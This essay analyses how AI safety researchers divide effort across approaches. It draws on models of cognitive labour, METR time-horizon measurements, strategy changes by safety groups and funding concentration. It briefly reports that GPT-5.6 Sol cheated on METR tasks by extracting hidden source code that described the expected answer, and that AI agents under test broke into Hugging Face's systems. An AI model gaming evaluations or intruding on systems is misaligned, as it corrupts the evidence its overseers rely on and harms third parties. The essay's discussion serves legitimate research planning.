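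Kitcher mainly wanted to know why scientists might not divide themselves this way. In his story, chemists can look for the structure of an important molecule by using X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so every chemist uses them, and they never find the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have had a better chance if a few had chosen the less promising method.

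A researcher can work on an approach without believing it is right. For example, they might give it only a 40% chance but choose it because nine other groups are working on the favourite. Kitcher discusses continental drift, which faced apparently overwhelming objections in the 1920s and 1930s. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks this was good for geology whether or not du Toit was being reasonable.

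Kitcher then shows that ambition can spread groups across approaches when good judgement doesn't. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and all groups on the successful approach have an equal chance of winning it. If all ten groups work on the favourite, they have a 54% chance of success between them, so each has a 5.4% chance of the prize. A group that moves to the alternative would have an 8% chance, so it has a reason to move. With independent 20% chances, groups keep moving until seven are on the favourite and three are on the alternative, because then no group gains by switching. The field's chance of success is then 67%, almost the best possible.

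The prize fails to divide groups well when approaches need a critical mass. In the gradual version, each of the ten groups on the favourite has a 6% chance of the prize, and a group that left alone would have less than 2%. All ten stay, so the field's chance of success is 0.60 when it could be 0.71. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors could solve this by taking their staff with them when they switch, so that several people "jump ship together". Even that wouldn't be enough in this example, because if four groups moved together, each would have a 5% chance of the prize, which is still worse than staying. Somebody would have to compensate them. A field therefore sometimes needs groups to move together, provided that they move to an approach that lacks people and enough others stay behind.

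Urgency favours concentration. In Kitcher's model of two rival theories, with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ of being true, everyone can commit to the likelier one or the field can test both. Committing to the true theory is worth $u_1$ and committing to the false one costs the same amount. Testing both settles the question with probability $p$, and settling it is worth a smaller amount $u_2$, because some of the effort went into the loser. If there are enough people to test both theories properly, dividing them is better when

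$$p\,u_2 > (q_1-q_2)\,u_1$$

With odds of 60 to 40, a 50% chance of settling the question, and $u_2$ worth half of $u_1$, the left side is $0.25u_1$ and the right side is $0.20u_1$, so the field should divide its effort. If an early answer is worth much more than a late one, $u_2$ is smaller relative to $u_1$ and the field should commit to the favourite. A group that expects advanced AI within two years therefore has more reason to back the favourite than one that expects it in fifteen, even if they agree about which approach is more likely to work.

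All these calculations assume that people know the odds and can see where everyone else is working. Kitcher admits that this is an idealisation, but argues that scientists often have a rough sense that a method has too many or too few people on it. In AI safety, it seems fair to assume that researchers can see how many people work on each approach, because most groups publish what they work on, but it is much less fair to assume that they know the odds. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of Michael Weisberg's research, outlines a different model in which each research approach is a point on a landscape, and scientists learn which parts are valuable only by exploring it.

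### When the groups share a signal

Groups that don't know the odds have to estimate them, and they may all use the same evidence. Suppose the two approaches look equally good at first, and each group then receives a signal that points to the right one 70% of the time. If all ten groups rely on one shared signal, they are all wrong 30% of the time, but if their errors are independent, the chance of that is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million.

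On average, seven groups choose correctly either way. But with a shared signal the number is always ten or zero, whereas independent groups usually put between five and nine on the right approach. Whether that is an improvement depends again on the returns:

| How the groups choose | Independent 20% chances | Nothing below eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| All follow one shared signal | 0.62 | 0.70 |
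| Each follows its own signal | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| All pool ten independent signals and follow the majority | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A shared signal is worse than independent signals when an approach needs only a few groups to succeed. When an approach needs eight groups, the shared signal is better, because groups that choose separately often spread across too many approaches for any to succeed.

Pooling does best in both columns. Ten groups that collect separate evidence and then follow the majority (tossing a coin for ties) pick the right approach about 90% of the time. Independence is therefore valuable mainly when groups collect evidence, and less so when they make the final choice. Ten groups that read the same benchmark result have only one signal between them, even if they discuss it at length.

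This also affects how much weight to give agreement among researchers. Some alignment theorists say they arrived at the same research problem from very different starting points, and others have taken that as a sign that the problem matters. Their agreement is some evidence, and anyone who changed topic merely to be different would be ignoring it. But it is weaker evidence if the theorists had spent years reading one another's work.

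### How long disagreement should last

The pooled groups in the table get all their evidence before they start. In real research, much of the evidence about an approach comes from people working on it, so that evidence stops arriving once they all leave. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) studies what happens then.

Zollman's historical example is the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. In the first half of the twentieth century, researchers suspected both acid and bacteria. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer published a study of stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, in which he found no bacteria living in the stomach. He had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant species well. Zollman writes that researchers then widely abandoned the bacterial explanation, and that this was reasonable because the study was large and careful. Robin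 Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that they cause most ulcers.

Researchers who later searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study concluded that the bacterial explanation had lost most of its supporters by the time he published. If so, his study didn't cause researchers to abandon that explanation, though it may have kept them from returning to it.

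Zollman's simulations don't depend on this example. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains a simple version with doctors. An old drug works 50% of the time and a new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor who currently prefers the new drug gives it to 1,000 patients and shares the results with her contacts. Doctors who prefer the old drug learn about the new one only from their contacts' results. If all the doctors come to prefer the old drug, no one tests the new one and they never discover their mistake.

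With such a small difference, about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients make the new drug look worse than the old one. If every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the new drug at once. If each doctor hears from only two neighbours in a ring, somebody is more likely to keep using the new drug until its advantage shows. Zollman found that these sparse networks were slower to agree but more often right. Giving the doctors stubborn initial beliefs had the same benefit. Combining the two made things worse, because the doctors then never agreed.

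Rosenstock and colleagues tested how far the result about networks holds by running at least 10,000 simulations for each of many settings. With six doctors and a new drug that works 51% of the time, the ring's advantage over the fully connected network is only about 2 percentage points. At 53% the advantage disappears, because fewer than 3% of batches are misleading. Even doctors who share everything then rarely reach the wrong conclusion, and the ring only slows them down. The advantage also shrinks with more doctors or more patients per batch. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that telling researchers to communicate less is a "robustly poor recommendation".

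The more general finding, that a period of disagreement helps, has held up much better. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many different things, from people's reluctance to change their habits to errors in communication, improve a team's solutions because they all keep several options under consideration for longer. Such mechanisms also cause delay, and *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that they do harm when they stop a community from agreeing quickly on a successful theory.

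AI safety probably resembles the hard settings, in which luck can mislead everyone. The field is small, and researchers get poor feedback about whether an approach works. *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023) notes that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has little "ground truth" compared with ordinary science. Still, Rosenstock and colleagues caution that real communities usually can't tell which setting they are in, and that the models are too simplified for a rough guess to suffice.

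Groups can publish all their results and still get the benefit, as long as somebody continues with the less popular approach. When nine of ten groups leave a topic after an alarming benchmark result, the tenth group's later results can bring them back if they were wrong to leave. The field may never discover the mistake if all ten leave.

### What a departure does to those who stay

A departure leaves a topic more neglected, which makes the remaining groups more valuable, but it can also cost them colleagues and tools. Either effect can be the larger one, depending on how many groups are left. Assuming that the approach is the right one, this is how much its chance of success falls when one group leaves:

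| Groups before one leaves | Independent 20% chances | Gradual build-up to eight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 8 points | 18 points |
| 2 | 16 points | 11 points |
| 1 | 20 points | 4 points |

If each group has an independent chance of success, every departure makes the remaining groups more important, so the last group matters most. If progress builds up gradually as groups approach a critical mass, this is true only until about half of the critical mass has gone. After that, each departure makes the remaining groups less useful, which gives them a good reason to leave too. This is the closest these models come to the harm that one fund's sales do to another, but it can happen without prices or debt. Unlike the harm from falling prices, it begins only when fairly few groups still work on an approach.

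Kidd's memo gives some reasons to think the build-up matters in alignment research. He argues that the scarcest people are research leads, who can choose a direction and keep adapting it as AI changes, and that engineers and other contributors are easier to train or hire. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works mostly on theory, had a long hiring freeze but immediately hired five people when one such lead joined. He thinks newcomers become leads fastest when they have good mentors and a cohort of peers to criticise their ideas. If he is right, losing a lead may leave several people without a supervisor, while an engineer is easier to replace.

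These are one person's impressions from 2023, and Kidd has a stake in the conclusion because he helps to run MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. He also wanted more small organisations pursuing agendas with "decorrelated failure modes", rather than everyone gathered in one place, because he thought large organisations dilute their focus. His view is compatible with several small groups on different agendas sharing the critical mass needed for mentorship.

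Departures do more damage if they are hard to reverse. A commenter on *Uncorrelated Bets* pointed out that a charity may close while its funders are supporting something better. Suppose a funder gives one grant this year and one next year. Project X is worth 10 each year. Project Y is worth 8 this year. Next year it has a 30% chance of being worth 20, and otherwise it will be worth less than X. Y closes unless it gets at least half of this year's grant.

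If the funder gives both grants to X, the total is 20. If it splits the first grant and then gives the second to whichever project looks better, the expected total is 22, with 9 this year and 13 next year. If Y's staff could disperse and reassemble without losing anything, the funder should give the whole first grant to X, for an expected total of 23. The less promising project deserves money this year only because the funder can't restart it later.

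## Records of researchers changing direction on the same evidence

The quality of the evidence for closing a project matters if the project can't restart once its staff have dispersed. For AI safety groups, much of that evidence is about timelines. People arguing about timelines repeatedly cite METR's chart of "time horizons", the field's closest equivalent to a price that everybody watches.

### How METR measures a time horizon

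METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do many of them against the clock, has each AI model attempt every task several times, and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve as

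$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for a task and $p$ is the model's chance of completing it. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The other parameter, $\beta$, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was little more than one hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can work alone, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone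 who knows the project.

Many forecasts depend on this chart. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that AI 2027, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, and its authors' later updates use the same concept and data. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one of METR's researchers in turn published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. If that researcher and the AI Futures Project arrive at similar dates, their forecasts are not independent.

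### How far one reading can move

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and recalculated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the data start. The last column below extends each trend from the 320 minutes METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 to a month of full-time work (about 167 hours).

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to reach 167 hours |
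|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 32 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 21 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 14 months |

A two-year project would finish before models reach the month-long horizon on the first trend and after they reach it on the other two. All three trends are reasonable summaries of the same chart. The 89-day figure uses the most recent models, which is a good reason to prefer it if progress has sped up, but it is based on the fewest data points.

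Part of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, though the models hadn't changed. Lowering the estimates for old models and raising those for new ones makes the trend line steeper. METR considered the new set better overall, and most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

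Then in March METR corrected a mistake. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which flattened them and pushed up the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent results by up to 20%. In the same review, METR tested other reasonable choices. Using only its private tasks would have lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of public machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did very well, explained almost all of the gap. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

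In one of these checks, METR's analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which made it cross 50% at a longer task length. METR still thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve, often by a factor of two in either direction.

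The June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went worse. The model often cheated, which for METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three estimates:

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
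| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR called none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly because of the long-term trend. Relying partly on the trend is sensible, but a measurement interpreted that way can't count as new evidence for the trend.

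Even when time-horizon measurements are good, a straight line on the chart may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take humans longer. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, some of the fast early growth was relatively easy to achieve, and the later growth is more impressive than the same multiple would suggest.

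Critics had already complained about the small samples. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the best models were in 2025. The task topics were public, so a company could train its models for them, perhaps without meaning to. A reply from METR's side in the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* conceded that the shortage of long tasks was a "real problem", but argued that the differences between models were still mostly significant. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that several shapes of future growth fit the data, which is more awkward for planners. In METR (2026), one of the original work's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

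Newer results are more mixed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented evidence from METR's tests of public models and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

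OpenAI's figures on its own research are also lower. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded alone on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Naam takes such data as evidence that the famous forecasts are badly wrong. A milder reading is that real research is messier than METR's tasks and AI is improving at both. The success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so these figures give a safety group little reason to relax.

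### Does a shared signal produce shared beliefs?

Two writers drew different lessons from nearly the same doubling time for AI time horizons. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025. He had thought that progress might be much faster, with horizons of eight hours by that August, so he concluded that AI was improving only somewhat faster than before. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* compared the new rate with the old estimate of seven months and took it to suggest a median of three years until AGI (artificial general intelligence). New models had come out between the two posts, so the evidence wasn't identical, but what each writer had expected clearly mattered.

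Researchers who are close to the data can still be surprised. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by someone who works at METR, describes the writer's forecasts for 2026. A month later, those for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative".

Published forecasts differ even more. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, citing METR's data and a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. One milestone they care about is the "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. METR's tasks are mostly programming, so the horizon is fairly direct evidence about that milestone. In the project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments didn't delay it.

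The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, used a much broader definition of AGI when it questioned its panel in April and May 2026. The system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions, each about when a single system will pass a list of tests. The "weakly general" system must, among other things, do well in a mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger one must also assemble a model car with a robot.

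| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, scenario | Superintelligence, if governments do nothing | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI, including a robotics test | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, strong forecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

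The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, which shows how much the definition of AGI matters, since the questions drew similar numbers of forecasters (about 1,800 and 1,900). The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Its experts' median chance of that was 80%, so the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not must be later than 2050.

These differences are too large to say that METR's chart has given all forecasters the same opinion. They also don't show how much forecasters disagree about AI, since one person could consistently expect automated programmers in 2029 and AI that beats good professionals at every desk job in 2045. A proper test would involve asking the same people the same question just before and just after a new METR reading.

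The closest thing to such a test came in November 2026. METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Scores on Anthropic's internal index had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR estimated an overall speed-up of about twofold and thought AI was responsible for most of it.

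thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report "updated many towards shorter timelines". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that the report changed the minds of experts who had thought this was further off. But thezvi changed his own views only slightly because he had already expected something similar.

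A shared signal should move people in the same direction, but they may still disagree afterwards. Suppose a result is three times as likely if AI research is speeding up as it would be otherwise. Someone who thought a speed-up 20% likely should move to 43%, while someone who thought it 80% likely should move to 92%. If both had planned to drop slow projects once the probability passed 40%, only the first would do so now, because the second would have dropped them already. A signal therefore causes many groups to switch at once only if many were just below their thresholds.

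### Changes of plan and the reasons people gave

The best-documented change of direction by a safety group predates METR's chart. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked for many years on the mathematics of making AI safe. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI would put policy and communications ahead of technical research and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Several researchers in its agent foundations group, which worked on the theory of rational agents, left later that year.

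Bourgon gave three reasons. By 2020, MIRI had judged that a research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. It had also come to think that alignment research in general was very unlikely to succeed in time. Finally, it saw an opportunity after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, because the public and politicians seemed much more willing to discuss the danger than it had expected. Only some of this was evidence about the speed of AI, and every other group could also see the public reaction to ChatGPT.

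Most of those groups did something else. *Have we already lost* (2026), the first post in a LessWrong series, describes the plan that its author thinks much of the community shared in mid-2024. The plan had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly by getting AI companies to promise in advance that they would pause if tests showed certain dangers.
2. Build AI systems strong enough to do useful research, and find ways to control them that work at least at that level.
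3. Use the AI systems' labour during the time bought to solve the remaining technical and policy problems.

People who accepted this plan put effort into Anthropic, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, safety techniques for current models, and scoping out research that AI might later speed up, such as mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts of a model compute). The author thinks the third step got the least attention and that many people hoped to improvise it.

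All four of those lines of work made more sense if halting AI was impossible for the moment and AI would later do much of the safety research. Evaluations were also worth less if companies wouldn't act on the results. Krakovna warned about this kind of overlap in her portfolio argument, where work on different topics depends on the same assumptions. METR's November finding about AI-designed evaluations bears on the assumption that AI would do much of the safety research, because designing evaluations is the sort of work that people hoped to hand over to it.

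*Have we already lost* says that by early 2026 many of the policy plans had failed, AI was progressing on a more aggressive timeline, and the community had lost its independence by going largely "all-in" on Anthropic. It still answers its title's question with no, partly because practical alignment work had gone better than expected. The piece is one person's quickly written recollection. A commenter objected that it described the plan of Constellation, a shared workspace for safety researchers in Berkeley, not the whole field's, and said that others had worked to keep different plans alive. MIRI's turn to policy is consistent with that objection.

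Other changes have had other causes. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI, partly because it saw a real chance of AGI by 2030. METR first published its chart that same month, so the chart probably didn't cause the decision. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Google DeepMind was effectively pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. Earlier in 2025, its interpretability team had published results showing that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a model, did worse than simpler methods at a practical task. A team that drops a tool because of such results is acting on evidence from its own experiments, not on METR's chart.

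The AI Futures Project became known for a scenario that predicted what would happen. It then spent most of a year on *AI 2040*, which recommends what governments should do. The project kept its short timelines when it made this change.

None of these cases looks much like a crowded exit. MIRI moved towards policy while others were investing in evaluations, and people mostly cited a mix of failed work, new opportunities and general expectations about AI. But only deliberate, well-explained changes leave such records. A student who decides against a doctorate, or a small group that lets a slow project lapse, rarely publishes an explanation.

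### After the agent incidents of mid-2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other hacking incidents involving AI agents became public that summer. If dramatic public events can make safety groups change course together, these incidents should have had that effect.

There is evidence of a shift inside OpenAI, which says its documented working weeks in safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September because of new hires and researchers who moved from other work. Growth picked up significantly after the company's response to the Hugging Face incident. However, OpenAI had the most direct reasons of anyone to change, since it was responsible for the agents and could reassign its own staff.

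No independent safety group seems to have announced a change of strategy because of the incidents. METR investigated them, but checking what AI systems can do was already its job. The 11 weeks at Anthropic began separately, when Anthropic invited METR to examine a claim in Anthropic's August risk report, according to Rodriguez. METR had also said in January that it was working on harder tests, so the longer tasks in November weren't a response to the events of July.

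This silence is only weak evidence that the groups did not change direction. Four months is a short time for an organisation with a year of funded work ahead of it, and a director might move two people to a new project without telling anyone outside. The incidents may also have changed few minds. A group that had spent years warning that AI agents would escape human control would have had little reason to change its plans when some agents escaped.

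### Sound updating or a shared mistake?

If ten groups shorten their projects this winter because of METR's report on Anthropic, it will be even harder than usual for outsiders to tell whether they share an insight or an error. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions, with the stated aim of keeping information from competitors. METR was free to publish its top-level conclusions about risk, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up rests mostly on reasoning that outsiders can't check, though METR's record makes it reasonable to trust the estimate anyway.

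The field's social habits make errors more likely to spread. Transformer describes researchers who live and work in a few places, publish on the same forums and often know one another well, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Another Transformer article, *Against the METR graph*, argues that flawed research can win over even experts if it adds rigour to a story they already accept. That charge is hard to prove, because METR and its critics have published most of the chart's weaknesses, and many people in the field argue about them. Groupthink usually involves less open disagreement. Researchers could also know all of a measurement's faults and still base their plans on it because nobody has anything better.

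Greenblatt had put a number on the speed-up he expected, so others can see how far METR's result was from it. If research groups also wrote down what result would make them change direction, and why, others could later check whether they had followed their own reasoning or one another. Without such records, it is a guess whether the field moved together out of herd instinct or because the evidence was good. Even with them, the final test is whether AI develops as the groups predicted, and that will come too late to help with this year's plans.

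### What it costs to change topic

A shared mistake would matter much less if researchers lost nothing by changing direction, because everyone could switch back. The best large-scale evidence on what they lose comes from outside AI safety. In *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues studied about 26 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2020 and more than 1.7 million US patents.

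They measured how far each paper was from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals that the two cite. Let $u$ list how often the earlier work cites each journal, and $v$ list the same for the new paper. The size of the pivot is

$$1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lvert u\rvert\,\lvert v\rvert}$$

A pivot of 0 means the author's new paper cites the same journals as their past work, in the same proportions, and a pivot of 1 means it cites none of them. If 80% of a chemist's past references were to chemistry journals and 20% to biology journals, and a new paper reverses those shares, the pivot is about 0.53. For patents, the researchers compared technology classes instead of journals.

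The researchers counted a paper as a hit if it was in the most-cited 5% for its field and year. Authors who stayed closest to their earlier work had a hit 7.4% of the time, and those who moved farthest had one 2.2% of the time. Patents showed a similar but less steep decline. The penalty for moving appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it grew over the five decades studied. It also appeared when the researchers compared different papers by the same person, so weaker scientists changing direction more often can't fully explain it.

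Still, people usually choose when to change topic, and a scientist may leave a field because her ideas have run out. COVID-19 reduced this problem by giving scientists in many fields a sudden reason to change topic that was unrelated to how their own work was going. Papers on COVID-19 had more impact than other papers at the same distance from their authors' earlier work. But even on this urgent and popular topic, impact fell the farther the authors had moved.

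Nobody assigned scientists to COVID-19 research at random, so in the pandemic test those who moved furthest from their earlier work may have been unusual in other ways. Hill and colleagues also studied researchers who had built on papers that were later retracted. These researchers had a reason to leave a topic, whereas the pandemic had drawn scientists to one. Larger moves again went with lower impact.

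Taken at face value, the two hit rates mean that a researcher who makes the longest kind of jump has less than a third of the chance of a hit. As a crude threshold, a hit in the new area would therefore have to be worth about 3.4 times as much as one in the old. A capability signal could easily justify the jump if it showed that the old project would be useless before it finished, but not if the project had only become a little less valuable, or if the signal might shrink by 40% when METR left out a few public tasks.

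There are good reasons not to apply the number directly to AI safety. Citations measure attention from other researchers, but a safety group may care more about whether one company adopts its method. Many safety researchers publish on forums or preprint servers, so comparing cited journals would misjudge how far some of them have moved. Many are also at the start of their careers, with little earlier work to move away from. The study can't show whether changing direction is easier in a young field, because nobody has twenty years of specialised knowledge to give up, or harder, because there are fewer textbooks and senior people to learn from.

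It also follows individuals, while in AI safety organisations often make the changes of plan. MIRI could avoid some of the penalty by hiring people who already knew policy instead of retraining its mathematicians. The mathematicians who left could avoid it too by continuing their old research elsewhere, provided somebody was still willing to fund it.

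## How shared funders can force AI safety groups to retreat together

AI safety groups mostly get their money from the same few donors, and one of those donors, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed within days in November 2022. This is the field's clearest example of a forced exit, because the groups that lost money hadn't changed their minds about their work.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supplied most of the Future Fund's money. The fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to *Future Fund*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its five-person team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a team member who went on to found Situational Awareness, later said that "from one day to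 the next, it was all gone", according to Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up* (2026). The team's resignation letter warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported.

Estimates of what the field lost when FTX collapsed vary because they count different things. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites the largest, a New York Times figure of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. That figure includes investments in companies, so it is a poor measure of what safety charities lost. The Future Fund's own grants came to around $100 million across all its causes. A hand-built dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety lists $18.7 million in named AI safety grants between February and August 2022,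 and also gives an estimate of about $32 million.

The dataset's compiler compares the $18.7 million with the roughly $160 million the fund had pledged, to warn about trusting announcements. The warning is sensible, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the pledge seems to have covered all the fund's causes.

Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers, had received $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million. In October 2023, almost a year after the collapse, FTX's new managers told a court that they wanted information about the payment to the Center, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. Grantees therefore worried that they wouldn't get the money FTX had promised and that they might have to return money they had already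 spent on salaries.

Other donors replaced the $18.7 million total fairly quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which then distributed money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $18 million in 2022 and between $33 million and $42 million in 2023, depending on the count. That increase roughly matched or exceeded the total. Government money also began to arrive in 2023, including £100 million for what became the UK's AI Safety Institute.

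Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder, did not obviously fill the gap. Its grants for technical safety research, excluding model evaluations, fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, according to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024). Its grants to Redwood fell from $10.7 million to $5.3 million, though one low year may mean little when a grant covers several years.

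It's hard to say whether the new money reached the groups that had lost funding. The dataset doesn't list recipients in a form that anyone could match to those groups, and a government institute's budget is little help to a researcher whose FTX grant never arrived. Redwood and the Center for AI Safety both survived. There is little sign that FTX's collapse ended a whole line of research, but individuals and tiny projects were the most likely to give up, and few of them would have left a public record.

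### How much depends on one donor now

Manifund's bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, lists thirteen funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100m |
| SFF | $35m | $64m |
| Seven others | $32m | $138m |
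| Total | $566m | $1,852m |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

These figures are rough. Coefficient's 2025 share would fall to 67% without the $85 million it gave through its fund for global catastrophic risks. Its 2026 share depends heavily on how much was given by the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI and had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. Coefficient's share would be 58% if the foundation gave only the $130 million it said in June that it was finalising, and 62% if it gave nothing.

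Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the shares. If $s_i$ is funder $i$'s share of the total, then

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

is the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. The thirteen funders come to 1.8 on the 2025 figures and 3.0 on the 2026 ones. By this measure the field is becoming less dependent on one source, although it still has far fewer independent sources than the list suggests.

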